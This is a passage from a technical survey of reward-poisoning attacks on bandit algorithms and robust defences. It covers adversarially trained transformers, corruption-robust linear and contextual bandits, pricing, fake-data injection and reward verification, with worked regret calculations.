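Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) made that comparison in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to act as the bandit algorithm. It reads the history of pulls and reported rewards and predicts which arm is best. Its parameters stay fixed during a run, so it learns about a new bandit problem only from that history.

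The network first trains on many bandit problems for which the trainers supply the best arm. It then trains on 200 problems at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the network's true reward, while the network learns to find the best arm from the falsified reports. The researchers call the result AT-DPT, for adversarially trained decision-pretrained transformer.

The main test has five arms with means drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a run lasts 500 rounds. In a randomly selected 40% of rounds, the attacker can add a fixed amount to the reported reward, with a different amount for each arm. A penalty discourages it from choosing amounts for which the square root of the sum of their squares exceeds 3.

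The table gives average regret over ten repetitions. Random play would have a regret of about 167. The robust version of UCB discards each arm's highest and lowest reports. Both robust baselines use settings that Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned for this test.

| Learner | No attack | Attack trained against this type of learner | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Same network without the second stage | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
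| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

AT-DPT also did well against attackers trained on the other learners, with average losses between 23.8 and 29.8. When trained with an attack limit of 1 instead of 3, it was still robust to larger attacks, losing 28.5 at a limit of 3 and 34.9 at a limit of 5.

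But the random attack, which involves no learning, did more damage to AT-DPT than any of these trained attackers, so they were not the worst possible. Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested each network with an attacker trained against a different copy of it. This guards against a network doing well only because it has overfit to its own attacker. A worst-case test would instead fix the finished network and train a new attacker to defeat it.

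They came closer to such a test by giving the attacker its own transformer, so that it could adapt its false reports to the history of the run. Regret for the AT-DPT network trained only on the simpler attacks rose from 22.8 to 88.1. A network trained against adaptive attackers had a regret of 37.1. Like the learners with wider intervals, it did worse without an attack, with an average regret of 21.3 instead of 13.8. The results varied considerably between repetitions.

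These results don't contradict the two-world argument, even though the total change to the rewards is far above √T. Sasnauskas and colleagues estimate that total at about 120 in the main test, where √T is about 22. The two-world argument applies only to an attacker who can falsify every report on the hidden arm. The attacker in their test cannot choose which rounds to attack, so about 60% of the reports on every arm are genuine.

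AT-DPT is also trained on problems that resemble the test problems, an advantage that the guarantees for ordinary algorithms don't assume. It can therefore learn which rewards are plausible and discount those that aren't. Sasnauskas and colleagues haven't proved that training reaches a stable balance between the network and the attackers, or that an approximate balance would be good enough, and they leave both questions to future work. AT-DPT therefore has no worst-case regret bound.

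## Does the same limit hold in linear, contextual and adversarial bandits?

The arms in earlier sections had nothing in common, so a report about one arm said nothing about the others. A site with 10,000 advertisements would more likely describe each one by a few features, such as topic and format, and use clicks on one to predict clicks on similar ones. In a linear bandit, the d features of an arm form a vector x, and its mean reward is the inner product

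⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d.

The weights θ are unknown but the same for all arms, so the learner has to estimate only d numbers. For a fixed list of K arms, clean regret can therefore be of order √(dT log K) instead of √(KT). With 10,000 advertisements, ten features and a million rounds, that is about 9,600 instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. In a contextual linear bandit, the available vectors change from round to round, for example because they also describe the current visitor, and the best clean regret is of order d√T. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which each arm has its own feature, so d = K.

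A false report about one arm now also changes what the learner infers about others. The limit on learners that don't know the budget still holds, but the number of features, d, largely replaces the number of arms.

### Linear rewards with a known budget

Like PE-WR, Bogunovic and colleagues' robust phased elimination algorithm works in phases of increasing length, but it does not need to pull every remaining arm. Each phase has three steps.

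1. The learner selects a small set of remaining arms whose features together cover all directions well. The size of this set is roughly proportional to d.
2. It pulls each selected arm at least a minimum number of times and averages that arm's reports. The minimum limits how far an attacker can move any one average.
3. It fits θ to the averages, predicts the reward of every remaining arm, and removes those that trail the best prediction by more than an allowance for chance and for an attack of size C.

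The regret is of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2) · C log T, up to smaller factors.

This method requires pulling the same arm many times, which may be impossible in a contextual bandit. He and colleagues instead modified OFUL, a standard contextual algorithm closely related to LinUCB. Both algorithms fit θ to all past reports by regression and add an uncertainty bonus to each prediction. The bonus is large for a vector that points in a direction the learner has rarely tried, and a false report in such a direction does the most damage.

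The modified algorithm, CW-OFUL, therefore gives each report the weight

w = min{1, α/u},

where u is the learner's uncertainty about the chosen arm and α is a threshold. With this weight, a false report of size c adds at most αc to the estimation error, as the algorithm measures it, so the whole attack adds at most αC. Setting α = √d/C limits the attack's effect to √d, about the same as the effect of random noise.

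The learner pays for this protection by learning less from the reports it discounts. To bound the regret, He and colleagues add up u over all rounds. Rounds with full weight contribute about √(dT), and rounds with reduced weight contribute about d/α = √d · C. Multiplying both by the width of the confidence intervals, about √d, gives regret of order

d√T + dC,

up to logarithmic factors. Earlier methods widened the intervals by C, which led to an attack term of dC√T. For ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 100, that term is a million, compared with 1,000 for CW-OFUL.

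If each arm has its own feature, these weights act much like SE-WR's wider intervals. With ten such arms and a budget of 1,000, the formula gives the first report about an arm only 0.3% of full weight, and the weight reaches 1 after about 200,000 pulls of that arm. Until then, the confidence interval shrinks roughly in proportion to C/N, as SE-WR's allowance for attack does.

The dC attack term is the best possible because an attacker can cause a loss of that order when there are d unrelated arms, even if the learner knows C.

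*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* extends the weights to rewards that depend on ⟨x, θ⟩ through a curve, as click probabilities do. The bound on the attack term grows to about κdC, where κ is 1 divided by the curve's smallest slope. In the usual click model, the slope at a click rate of p is p(1 − p), so κ is about 11 if rates can fall to 10%, and about 101 if they can fall to 1%. The paper's lower bound is still dC, which leaves open whether the factor κ is necessary.

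### How the threshold changes when the budget is unknown

The earlier two-world calculation with K arms adapts a result by He and colleagues for d dimensions. If a learner guarantees an expected clean regret of at most R on every problem, then on some problem an attack with a budget of order

R/d

makes its regret linear. Here the attacker hides the direction that the learner explores least.

In a contextual bandit with d features, an algorithm with the best clean regret, R = d√T, has a threshold of R/d = √T, which doesn't depend on d. CW-OFUL reaches this threshold by assuming an attack budget of √T, so it doesn't need to know the actual budget C.

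Shared features can therefore make a learner much harder to defeat. If the 10,000 advertisements shared no features, a learner with clean regret of order √(KT) could withstand a budget of only about √(T/K) = 10 over a million rounds. With ten shared features, CW-OFUL withstands about 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. This comparison assumes that the linear model is correct.

A learner can also tolerate larger attacks by accepting a higher clean regret R. He et al. show that CW-OFUL with an assumed budget of R/d has regret of order R under any attack within that budget. Any learner with clean regret R can suffer linear regret once the budget is a large enough multiple of R/d. These results determine the trade-off between clean regret and protection in linear bandits, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

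This threshold still held in October 2026. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu cite it as proof that the trade-off with clean regret is unavoidable when θ is fixed. They study a harder problem, in which θ changes, and list the best regret for an unknown budget in that setting as an open question.

The threshold disappears if the adversary has to commit to its corruption before the learner draws an arm. He et al. note that combining CW-OFUL with the model-selection method of Wei, Dann and Zimmert gives regret of order d√T + dC′ without knowledge of the corruption budget C′.

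Varied contexts can also remove the limit, even when the attacker acts after the learner chooses. Bogunovic and colleagues studied a greedy learner that always picks the arm with the highest predicted reward and never explores deliberately. If the features vary enough at random from round to round, the learner's regret is of order (√(dT) + C) divided by a measure of that variety, and it doesn't need to know C. The learner keeps receiving reports about every feature direction whatever its current estimates, so the attacker cannot hide a direction with a few false reports. A site whose visitors are all alike would not have this protection.

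### When the true rewards also change

In an adversarial bandit, the true rewards have no fixed means because an adversary can choose a new θ in every round. Regret compares the learner with the single action that would have earned the most over the whole run.

An algorithm that can handle any sequence of rewards can still fail when rewards are falsely reported, as Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*. A change to θ changes the rewards of all actions in a linear pattern, whereas an attacker can falsify one action's reward and leave similar actions alone. Regret is also still calculated from the true rewards, not the false reports.

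For K unrelated arms, Di and Gu credit Yang and colleagues (2020) with a regret bound of √(KT log K) + KC log T. In that work, the true rewards are fixed in advance, the attacker acts after seeing the chosen arm, and the learner knows C. The attack term, KC log T, is nearly the same as when each arm has a fixed mean reward.

The next table lists the bounds for linear rewards and a known budget, omitting logarithmic factors other than log K.

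| True rewards | Attacker acts | Source | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed θ | after the choice | Bogunovic and colleagues | √(dT log K) + d^(3/2) · C |
| Fixed θ | after the choice | He and colleagues | d√T + dC |
| Fixed θ | before the choice | Liu and colleagues | d√T + √d · C′ |
| Changing θ | before the choice | Liu and colleagues | d√T + √d · C′ |
| Changing θ | after the choice | Liu and colleagues | √(d³T) + dC |
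| Changing θ | after the choice | Di and Gu | √(dT log K) + dC |

If the learner randomizes, an adversary who must commit before the learner acts does less damage by a factor of √d. Liu and colleagues prove that any deterministic learner can still lose on the order of dC′. Their algorithm for fixed θ resembles robust phased elimination, except that it draws arms at random from the selected set instead of pulling each one a planned number of times.

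Di and Gu removed the extra factor of √d from the first term for an attacker who acts second. This was difficult because standard estimators magnify a false report by up to 1/p when the learner draws an action with probability p. Their algorithm gives every action i a radius rᵢ of at least 1. When the learner draws action j, the algorithm divides the report by rⱼ and adjusts the rest of the formula so that, without an attack, the estimates are still correct on average. If the radii are large enough, a false report of size c changes the estimate for action i by at most 3c · rᵢ, whichever action the learner drew.

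This step limits the total damage but doesn't remove the magnification, since the radius of a rarely drawn action can still be as large as 1/p. Because the radii never decrease, the whole attack can lower the estimated total for action i by at most 3C times that action's latest radius. The algorithm adds a bonus at least that large when it sets its probabilities, which stops the attacker from making a good action look hopeless.

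The bonus also favours bad actions, but this adds little regret because an action's radius grows only when the learner rarely draws it. For unrelated arms, the radius is about 1/p, where p is the probability of drawing the arm. When this probability falls from p to p/2, the radius grows by about 1/p. Multiplying this increase by the new probability gives about 1/2, so each halving adds regret of order C. The algorithm sets a minimum probability that allows only about log T halvings, if K is not much larger than T. For d arms, the total is of order dC log T.

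The bonus contains C, so the learner must know the budget or an upper bound on it. The method is also slow for large action sets. It extends to continuous sets with regret of order d√T + dC, but it must then run on a grid whose size grows exponentially with d. According to Di and Gu, the AI models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy, and the two researchers audited the proofs.

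### Lipschitz bandits, pricing and search

In a Lipschitz bandit, the arms are points in a continuous space, and nearby points have similar rewards. The two-world argument also works here if the attacker hides a whole region. Suppose the arms are the points from 0 to 1 and the mean reward changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. In world 1, the reward is 1/2 at point 0 and quickly falls to 1/4 everywhere else. The rest of the line contains nine separate regions of width 0.1. A learner with clean regret R can pull arms in these regions at most 4R times, so at least one region gets at most 4R/9 pulls. In world 2, that region has a peak of 3/4, and the attacker hides it by lowering each report by at most 1/2. A budget of 2R/9 is therefore enough to make regret linear.

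Pricing is similar, but the seller receives less information. A buyer arrives with a hidden valuation, and the seller posts a price and learns only whether the buyer buys. The seller loses the whole sale if the price is above the valuation, and loses the difference if it is below. The attack budget is now the number of rounds the attacker can falsify.

Suppose that every buyer's valuation is 1/2 in world 1 and 1 in world 2. In world 1, each price above 1/2 loses 1/2, so a seller with clean regret R posts at most 2R such prices. In world 2, the attacker reports "no sale" whenever the price is above 1/2. Prices of 1/2 or less produce a sale in both worlds, so the seller can't tell the two worlds apart. With R = 200 and a million buyers, 400 false reports are enough to cause a loss of at least 499,800, because the seller loses at least 1/2 on each of the other 999,600 buyers.

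Castiglioni and Stradi (2026), in *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing*, study valuations that depend linearly on d features. If the seller knows C, their algorithm has regret of order

Cd + d² log T,

even when the attacker decides after seeing the price. It stores past observations in many separate sets and derives an estimate of the valuation from each. Since one false observation can spoil only one set, the seller can discard enough of the highest estimates to be sure that its price is not too high.

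When C is unknown, they add a term of order d log² T, and the guarantee holds with high probability. But the attacker must now decide which rounds to falsify before the seller draws a price. If the attacker could decide after the draw, about log² T false reports would be enough to defeat a seller whose clean regret is log² T, by the calculation with two valuations. For a million buyers, log² T is about 190.

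Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that not knowing the budget worsens the regret a seller can guarantee, even against this weaker attacker. No seller can guarantee, for every C and with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of order C plus a term smaller than order log² T, even if all buyers have the same valuation.

Their proof again compares valuations of 1/2 and 1. If clean regret were of smaller order than log² T, the seller would rarely post prices above 1/2. Among about log T separate intervals, at least one would then probably contain far fewer than log T of these high prices. The attacker falsifies the s rounds before that interval as needed, then falsifies s more rounds at random inside it. The interval's length is a fixed multiple of s, so each high price has a fixed chance of falling in a falsified round. Because high prices are so few, the chance of covering all of them is greater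 than 1/T. When that happens, the seller keeps its price too low for the whole interval and loses more than the guarantee allows.

Contextual search is an exception to the limit. The learner guesses an unknown value, such as the right drug dose for a patient, and finds out only whether the guess was too high or too low. Its loss is the distance between the guess and the true value. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) assumes that similar patients need similar doses. When each patient is described by one feature, regret is of order C log T, even though the learner doesn't know C and the attacker acts after seeing the guess.

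Here the learner can check its estimates with almost no loss. If it estimates that the right dose is between 40 and 41, a guess of 41 stays close to that estimate and shows whether the true dose is higher. To hide an error, the attacker would have to falsify such checks repeatedly. Zuo's algorithm divides patients into groups and keeps a range of plausible doses for each. Whenever it splits a group, it tests both ends of the range for each new group. If either answer contradicts the range, the algorithm discards the range and starts a new search, which takes about log T guesses.

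In pricing, by contrast, checking whether the valuation is higher may lose the sale. For sellers who don't know C, Zuo's bound with d features is of order

T^(d/(d+1)) + C · T^(1/(d+1)),

up to logarithmic factors. The second term reaches T when C is of order T^(d/(d+1)), which is also the order of the clean regret. This is the threshold from the calculation with two valuations.

### Targets that an attacker cannot force cheaply

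With unrelated arms, an attacker can force the learner to choose any target arm if it is allowed to lower the reported rewards of the other arms far enough. Shared features can make this impossible. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three arms and θ = (1, 1).

| Arm | Features | True reward | Apparent reward if θ looks like (a, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
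| 1 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + a |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − a |

A successful attack makes the learner pull arm 1 in nearly every round. For the total change to the rewards to grow more slowly than T, most of the rewards reported for arm 1 must be essentially true, and from these the learner can infer that the second weight is 1. The attacker can influence only the learner's estimate of the first weight, a. But the apparent rewards of arms 2 and 3 add up to 4 for any value of a, so at least one of them is always 2 or more, and arm 1 never looks best.

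Without arm 3, the attack works because the attacker can report rewards as if θ were (−2, 1), which lowers arm 2's apparent reward to 0 and leaves the target's at 1.

The general condition asks whether some false weight vector θ̃, within the allowed length, satisfies two requirements:

- the target has the same reward under θ̃ as under the true θ;
- every other arm has a reward at least ε lower, for some ε > 0.

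Wang, Xu and Wang prove that the attacker can force the target with a budget that grows more slowly than T if and only if such a θ̃ exists. When it does, the attack with known means takes its false reports about the other arms from θ̃ and works against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T. Without such a θ̃, even ordinary LinUCB resists every attack with a budget that grows more slowly than T.

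This protects the learner from one target, but the attacker can still force linear regret. In the example, the attacker can target arm 3 and report rewards as if θ were (−1, 0). Arm 3 keeps its true reward of 1, while arms 1 and 2 appear to give 0 and −1. The condition holds, so the attack succeeds with a budget that grows more slowly than T. The learner still loses 2 in nearly every round, as it would with arm 1.

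Full protection requires that an attacker be unable to force the learner to choose any inferior arm. For instance, suppose there are only two arms, both with positive rewards, and the second arm's features are exactly twice the first's. The learner can then infer from true reports about the first arm that the second arm's reward is twice as large.

An attacker who doesn't know θ can test the condition during the attack. In Wang, Xu and Wang's two-stage method, the attacker first makes the target look best, so that the learner pulls it often and reveals its true reward. The attacker then checks whether a suitable θ̃ exists and, if so, reports rewards based on it. The attack needs a budget of at most order T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against robust phased elimination, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, all on problems that met the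 condition, both this attack and the version that knows θ succeeded against both learners.

These budgets are upper limits on what an attack needs, and a much smaller one may be enough. When the arms are unrelated, LinUCB pulls a clearly inferior arm only about log T times, so by the two-world argument a budget of that order can make its regret linear. This contradicts a remark by Wang, Xu and Wang that LinUCB's regret stays sublinear under every attack of smaller order than √T. The remark can't hold for LinUCB's standard confidence intervals, which would have to be wider.

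*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to linear Markov decision processes, in which an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. The attacker now wants to force a policy, a rule that selects an action in every situation. To do so, it needs false rewards that keep the true rewards for the policy's own actions but give each of those actions a higher total of present and expected future reward than any alternative. This must hold in every situation the policy can reach. With only one step, the condition reduces to the one for linear bandits.

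For example, suppose action A amounts to tossing a fair coin and then taking either action B or action C. The features of A are then the average of the features of B and C. Under any false reward weights, the total value of A is also the average of the values of B and C, so the attacker cannot make A strictly better than both. Forcing a policy that relies on A would take a budget proportional to T.

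Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the condition on standard reinforcement learning tasks, after fitting a linear model to each. Attacks were much harder on the tasks that the condition classified as robust. The theorem covers only the fitted model, so it doesn't guarantee that the original task is safe.

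## What changes when the attacker is restricted or the learner can check rewards?

In the two-world argument, the attacker can rewrite every report about the hidden arm, and the learner has no other information about that arm. Real attackers often have less access, and some learners can check part of their data. Restricting the attacker usually raises the budget an attack needs without preventing the attack, but a fairly small number of reliable checks can keep regret sublinear even if the attacker's budget is unlimited.

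### Rewards that must stay between 0 and 1

The cheapest attack on UCB uses a few reports so low that no real arm could produce them, and its cost grows only as √log T. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues require every report to lie between 0 and 1, which raises the cost to order log T. Their attacker reports 0 whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target. If the target's true mean is μ, every other arm then appears to be worse by μ, so an algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls each of them about log T / μ² times. The expected cost is at most of order

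(K − 1) · log T / μ².

UCB resists any attack whose budget is of smaller order than log T because it keeps returning to every arm. In the version that Rangi and colleagues study, an arm pulled N times by round t gets a bonus of √(8 ln t / N). This bonus is about 2.8 or more if the arm has had fewer than about ln t pulls. An arm with more than 8 ln t pulls has an index below 2, since its average can't exceed 1. UCB therefore goes back to the neglected arm whatever rewards are reported. With ten arms, this guarantees about 13 pulls of each in a million rounds. An attacker with such a small budget can't shift an average over that many reports enough to outweigh the bonus.

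So a logarithmic budget can still cause linear regret, but the factor 1/μ² matters when the target rarely yields a reward. In the example with ten advertisements, when the attacker erased every click on the others, a target with a 5% click rate got about 919,000 of a million displays. With a 1% click rate, the same calculation would give it only about 326,000. If the target never drew a click, erasing the others' clicks would make all ten look alike.

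### Adding false records instead of altering true ones

Zeng and colleagues' 2025 paper on fake data injection considers an attacker who can't alter genuine reports but can add fake ones. On an app that recommends restaurants, for example, the attacker can register fake accounts and rate any restaurant, including ones the app isn't recommending at the time. Each fake record names an arm and a reward within the valid range, and the learner treats it as an ordinary pull. The paper measures the attack by either the number of fake records or the sum of their distances from the arms' true means.

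Against UCB, the attacker deals with each non-target arm in two steps.

1. It waits until the arm has log T / δ₀² pulls, where δ₀ is a constant of its choice. From then on, the arm's bonus is at most 3σδ₀ for the rest of the run.
2. It adds records with the lowest valid reward until the arm's average is below the target's by 3σδ₀, plus an allowance of 2β in case the target's average has been lucky.

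With high probability, UCB never pulls that arm again. For example, with σ = 0.5, δ₀ = 0.2 and a million rounds, the attacker waits until the arm has been pulled 346 times. Lowering the arm's average reward from 0.9 to 0.3 then takes 692 more pulls with the reward recorded as 0.

By the theorem, for a fixed δ₀ and a target far enough above the lowest valid reward, about log T fake records per arm are enough to make UCB choose the target in all but about log T rounds per arm. The attacker can therefore still force linear regret with a sublinear number of fake records. Zeng and colleagues extend the result to any algorithm that rarely pulls an arm whose average stays below another's, which includes Thompson sampling and ε-greedy. The attacker then needs fake records in proportion to the arm's genuine pulls, including those made after the attack.

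Adding all the records at once might look suspicious, so the attacker can add small batches and wait between them, as long as each batch keeps UCB away from the arm until the next one arrives. The required attack budget is still of the same order.

The theorem requires the lowest valid reward to be more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀ below the target's mean. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 5.7, which no click rate can satisfy. But Zeng and colleagues note that the margin only has to hold when the attacker adds the records, and by then β is much smaller. After 346 pulls of the target, an average reward above about 0.62 is enough. For a less popular target, the attacker has to choose a smaller δ₀ and wait longer.

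### What the fake-data experiments found

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on UCB with data from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They picked ten films, generated ratings of 0 or 1 from each film's average, and made the least popular film the target. Over a million rounds and 20 runs, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker added the records all at once or in batches of up to ten. The attacker waits for 346 pulls of each other film, which accounts for most of the remaining rounds.

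The attack's success depended almost entirely on when the attacker added the fake records. When the attacker added the same number for each film at random times, the learner chose the target only 0.02% of the time, probably because popular films soon collect so many genuine ratings that a few hundred fake ones hardly change the average.

The synthetic experiment used Thompson sampling and ten arms with means from 0.90 down to 0.45. An average of 17.65 fake records, about two for each of the other nine arms, made the learner choose the worst arm, the attacker's target, 99.99% of the time. The attack on an arm begins after 14 pulls, when two fake rewards of zero would lower an average of 0.90 only to about 0.79, far above the target's 0.45. The experiment must therefore have allowed fake rewards well below zero, so it provides little evidence about attacks with rewards bounded between 0 and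 1.

The attack also depends on genuine reports becoming rare once the learner abandons an arm. For example, if customers find a restaurant on their own and keep rating it, their reviews dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues show that the attack still needs only a sublinear number of fake records if these genuine reviews arrive at a sublinear rate, but may need a linear number if the reviews arrive at a constant rate.

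### An attacker who must finish before the learner starts

Many systems give a bandit algorithm historical data to start from. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues study an attacker who can add valid records to that data but has no access afterwards. The attacker still needs only about K log T records to force UCB to choose the target arm, provided that arm's mean reward is a fixed distance above the lowest possible reward.

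A target at the very bottom of the range needs promotion as well. Suppose the target advertisement never gets a real click. To keep its average above some small level z until the end of the run, the attacker needs about zT fake clicks. It also needs enough fake non-clicks on each other advertisement to bring that arm's bonus below z, which takes about 9σ² log T / z² records per arm. Raising z increases the first cost and reduces the second. At the best z, the total is of order

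T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3),

and two thirds of the records are fake clicks on the target. For ten advertisements and σ = 0.5, the formula gives about 124,000 records for a million visitors and 68 million for ten billion, so their share of the visitors falls from 12% to 0.7%. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for long horizons, no attack that makes UCB choose such a target in every round can need substantially fewer.

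Promotion also helps an attacker who alters reports. In an earlier example, the best arm gave a reward of 1/2 and the others gave 0, and hiding the best arm took a budget of T/(2K) because the attacker couldn't make it look worse than the rest. Suppose the attacker also raises one inferior arm's reports by z on average, which uses at most zT of the budget. A learner with clean regret R then pulls the other arms at most R/z times, so hiding the best arm takes at most R/(2z). The best choice of z gives a total of √(2RT), which is sublinear whenever R is. A lower limit on rewards therefore increases the budget this attack needs but doesn't prevent it.

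### Checking some of the rewards

Rangi and colleagues also study a learner that can check the true reward in any round, through a secure channel or an audit. In the two noise-free worlds, one check of arm 2 would return 3/8 and expose the attack. With noisy rewards, the learner needs more checks.

Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T. It then pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further reports. The attacker can falsify every unchecked reward without any effect. Regret is of order Σₖ log T / Δₖ, the same as without an attack, and the expected number of checks is of order

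Σₖ log T / Δₖ².

For the ten advertisements, that is about 50,000 checks for a million visitors and 83,000 for ten billion, ignoring constants. The number depends on the gaps, and if they are tiny, the learner may still be checking when the run ends. A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids a separate exploration phase and has guarantees of the same order.

A learner needs at least about log T reward checks to keep its regret logarithmic against every attacker. To prove this, Rangi and colleagues consider an attacker who reports 0 in every unchecked round, so only the checked rewards are informative. After n checks, the chance of mistaking an inferior arm for the best one is still at least about e^(−dn), where d measures how different the arms' rewards are. Logarithmic regret over T rounds requires this chance to fall to about log T / T, which takes roughly log T / d checks.

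If the learner can make only B checks and the attacker's budget is unlimited, the worst-case regret is at least of order

T · √(K/B).

The proof uses one arm that is slightly better than the rest and an attacker who replaces every unchecked reward with a fair coin flip. B checks divided among K arms are not enough to detect a gap much smaller than √(K/B), so the learner may lose that much in every round. With ten arms and a million rounds, the total loss is about 100,000 for 1,000 checks and 10,000 for 100,000 checks, again ignoring constants. The bound falls to the usual √(KT) only when B is as large as T.

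Rangi and colleagues therefore call full recovery impossible when B is of smaller order than T, but regret can still be sublinear. A learner can divide its B checks equally among the K arms and then stay with the arm that has the highest checked average. By a standard calculation, its regret is at most about B + T√(K log K / B), which is sublinear if B grows with T, but more slowly. The learner doesn't need to know the attack budget. The attacker can still force linear regret only if B stays fixed as T grows.

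A learner that relies only on checks gives up the information in unchecked reports, which is wasteful if the attack is small. Secure-BARBAR uses both. It modifies BARBAR, the algorithm for adversaries who must commit before the draw, by keeping each arm's estimated mean within a certain distance of its checked average. Corruption can then add no more than about

K · min{C′, T/√(B/K)}

to the regret, up to logarithmic factors. For an attacker who sees the chosen arm, Rangi and colleagues outline a similar combination with robust phased elimination, but it requires knowing the attack budget.

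### Settling for a fixed share of the best reward

Zuo weakens the learner's goal instead of giving it more information. The learner aims for a competitive ratio of 1 − ε rather than sublinear regret. Its total true reward must be at least (1 − ε) · Tμ⋆, minus a loss that grows more slowly than T. The guarantee holds for every sublinear attack budget, and the learner doesn't need to know that budget.

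The method, called a smoothed myopic response, is ε-greedy with a constant ε. A myopic learner would always pull the arm that currently looks best. This learner smooths that choice by pulling each of the other arms with fixed probability ρ = ε/K, however bad it looks.

An attack of size C can mislead this learner for only about C/(ρΔ) rounds, as with the earlier learner that explored at a fixed rate.

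Zuo simulated two arms with click rates of 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds. The attacker had a budget of 1,000 and erased every click on the better arm until the budget ran out. More exploration helped the learner find the better arm sooner but reduced its reward later. The figures below are calculated for the same setup, ignoring chance.

| Probability ρ of pulling the other arm | Rounds misled | Share of the best reward under attack | Share without an attack |
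|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | all 100,000 | 42% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 66,700 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 33,300 | 78% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 16,700 | 82% | 88% |

Zuo's other method, the quantal response, comes from behavioural economics, where it describes people who usually but not always choose the best option. It divides each arm's average by the highest average and pulls the arm with probability proportional to e^(λ × ratio). Arms with averages close to the highest get more exploration than arms with much lower averages. The proof sets λ = 2K/ε, which is 200 for ten arms and ε = 0.1. If an attacker erased every click on the best arm, the probability of pulling that arm would fall to about e^(−200), and the learner would never pull it again in any realistic run. With this λ, the guarantee applies only at horizons too long to matter in practice.

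Both methods have linear regret by design, even without an attack, so the two-world argument doesn't rule them out. Zuo notes that the argument does rule out a ratio that approaches 1 under every sublinear budget.

The guarantee is more useful when the arms' rewards differ more. If the best advertisement has a click rate of 10% and the others 5%, a ratio of 0.9 rules out showing an inferior one to nearly everyone, because that would earn only about half the best reward. If the rates were 10% and 9.5%, the same guarantee would allow the learner to always show an inferior one, which gives a ratio of 0.95.
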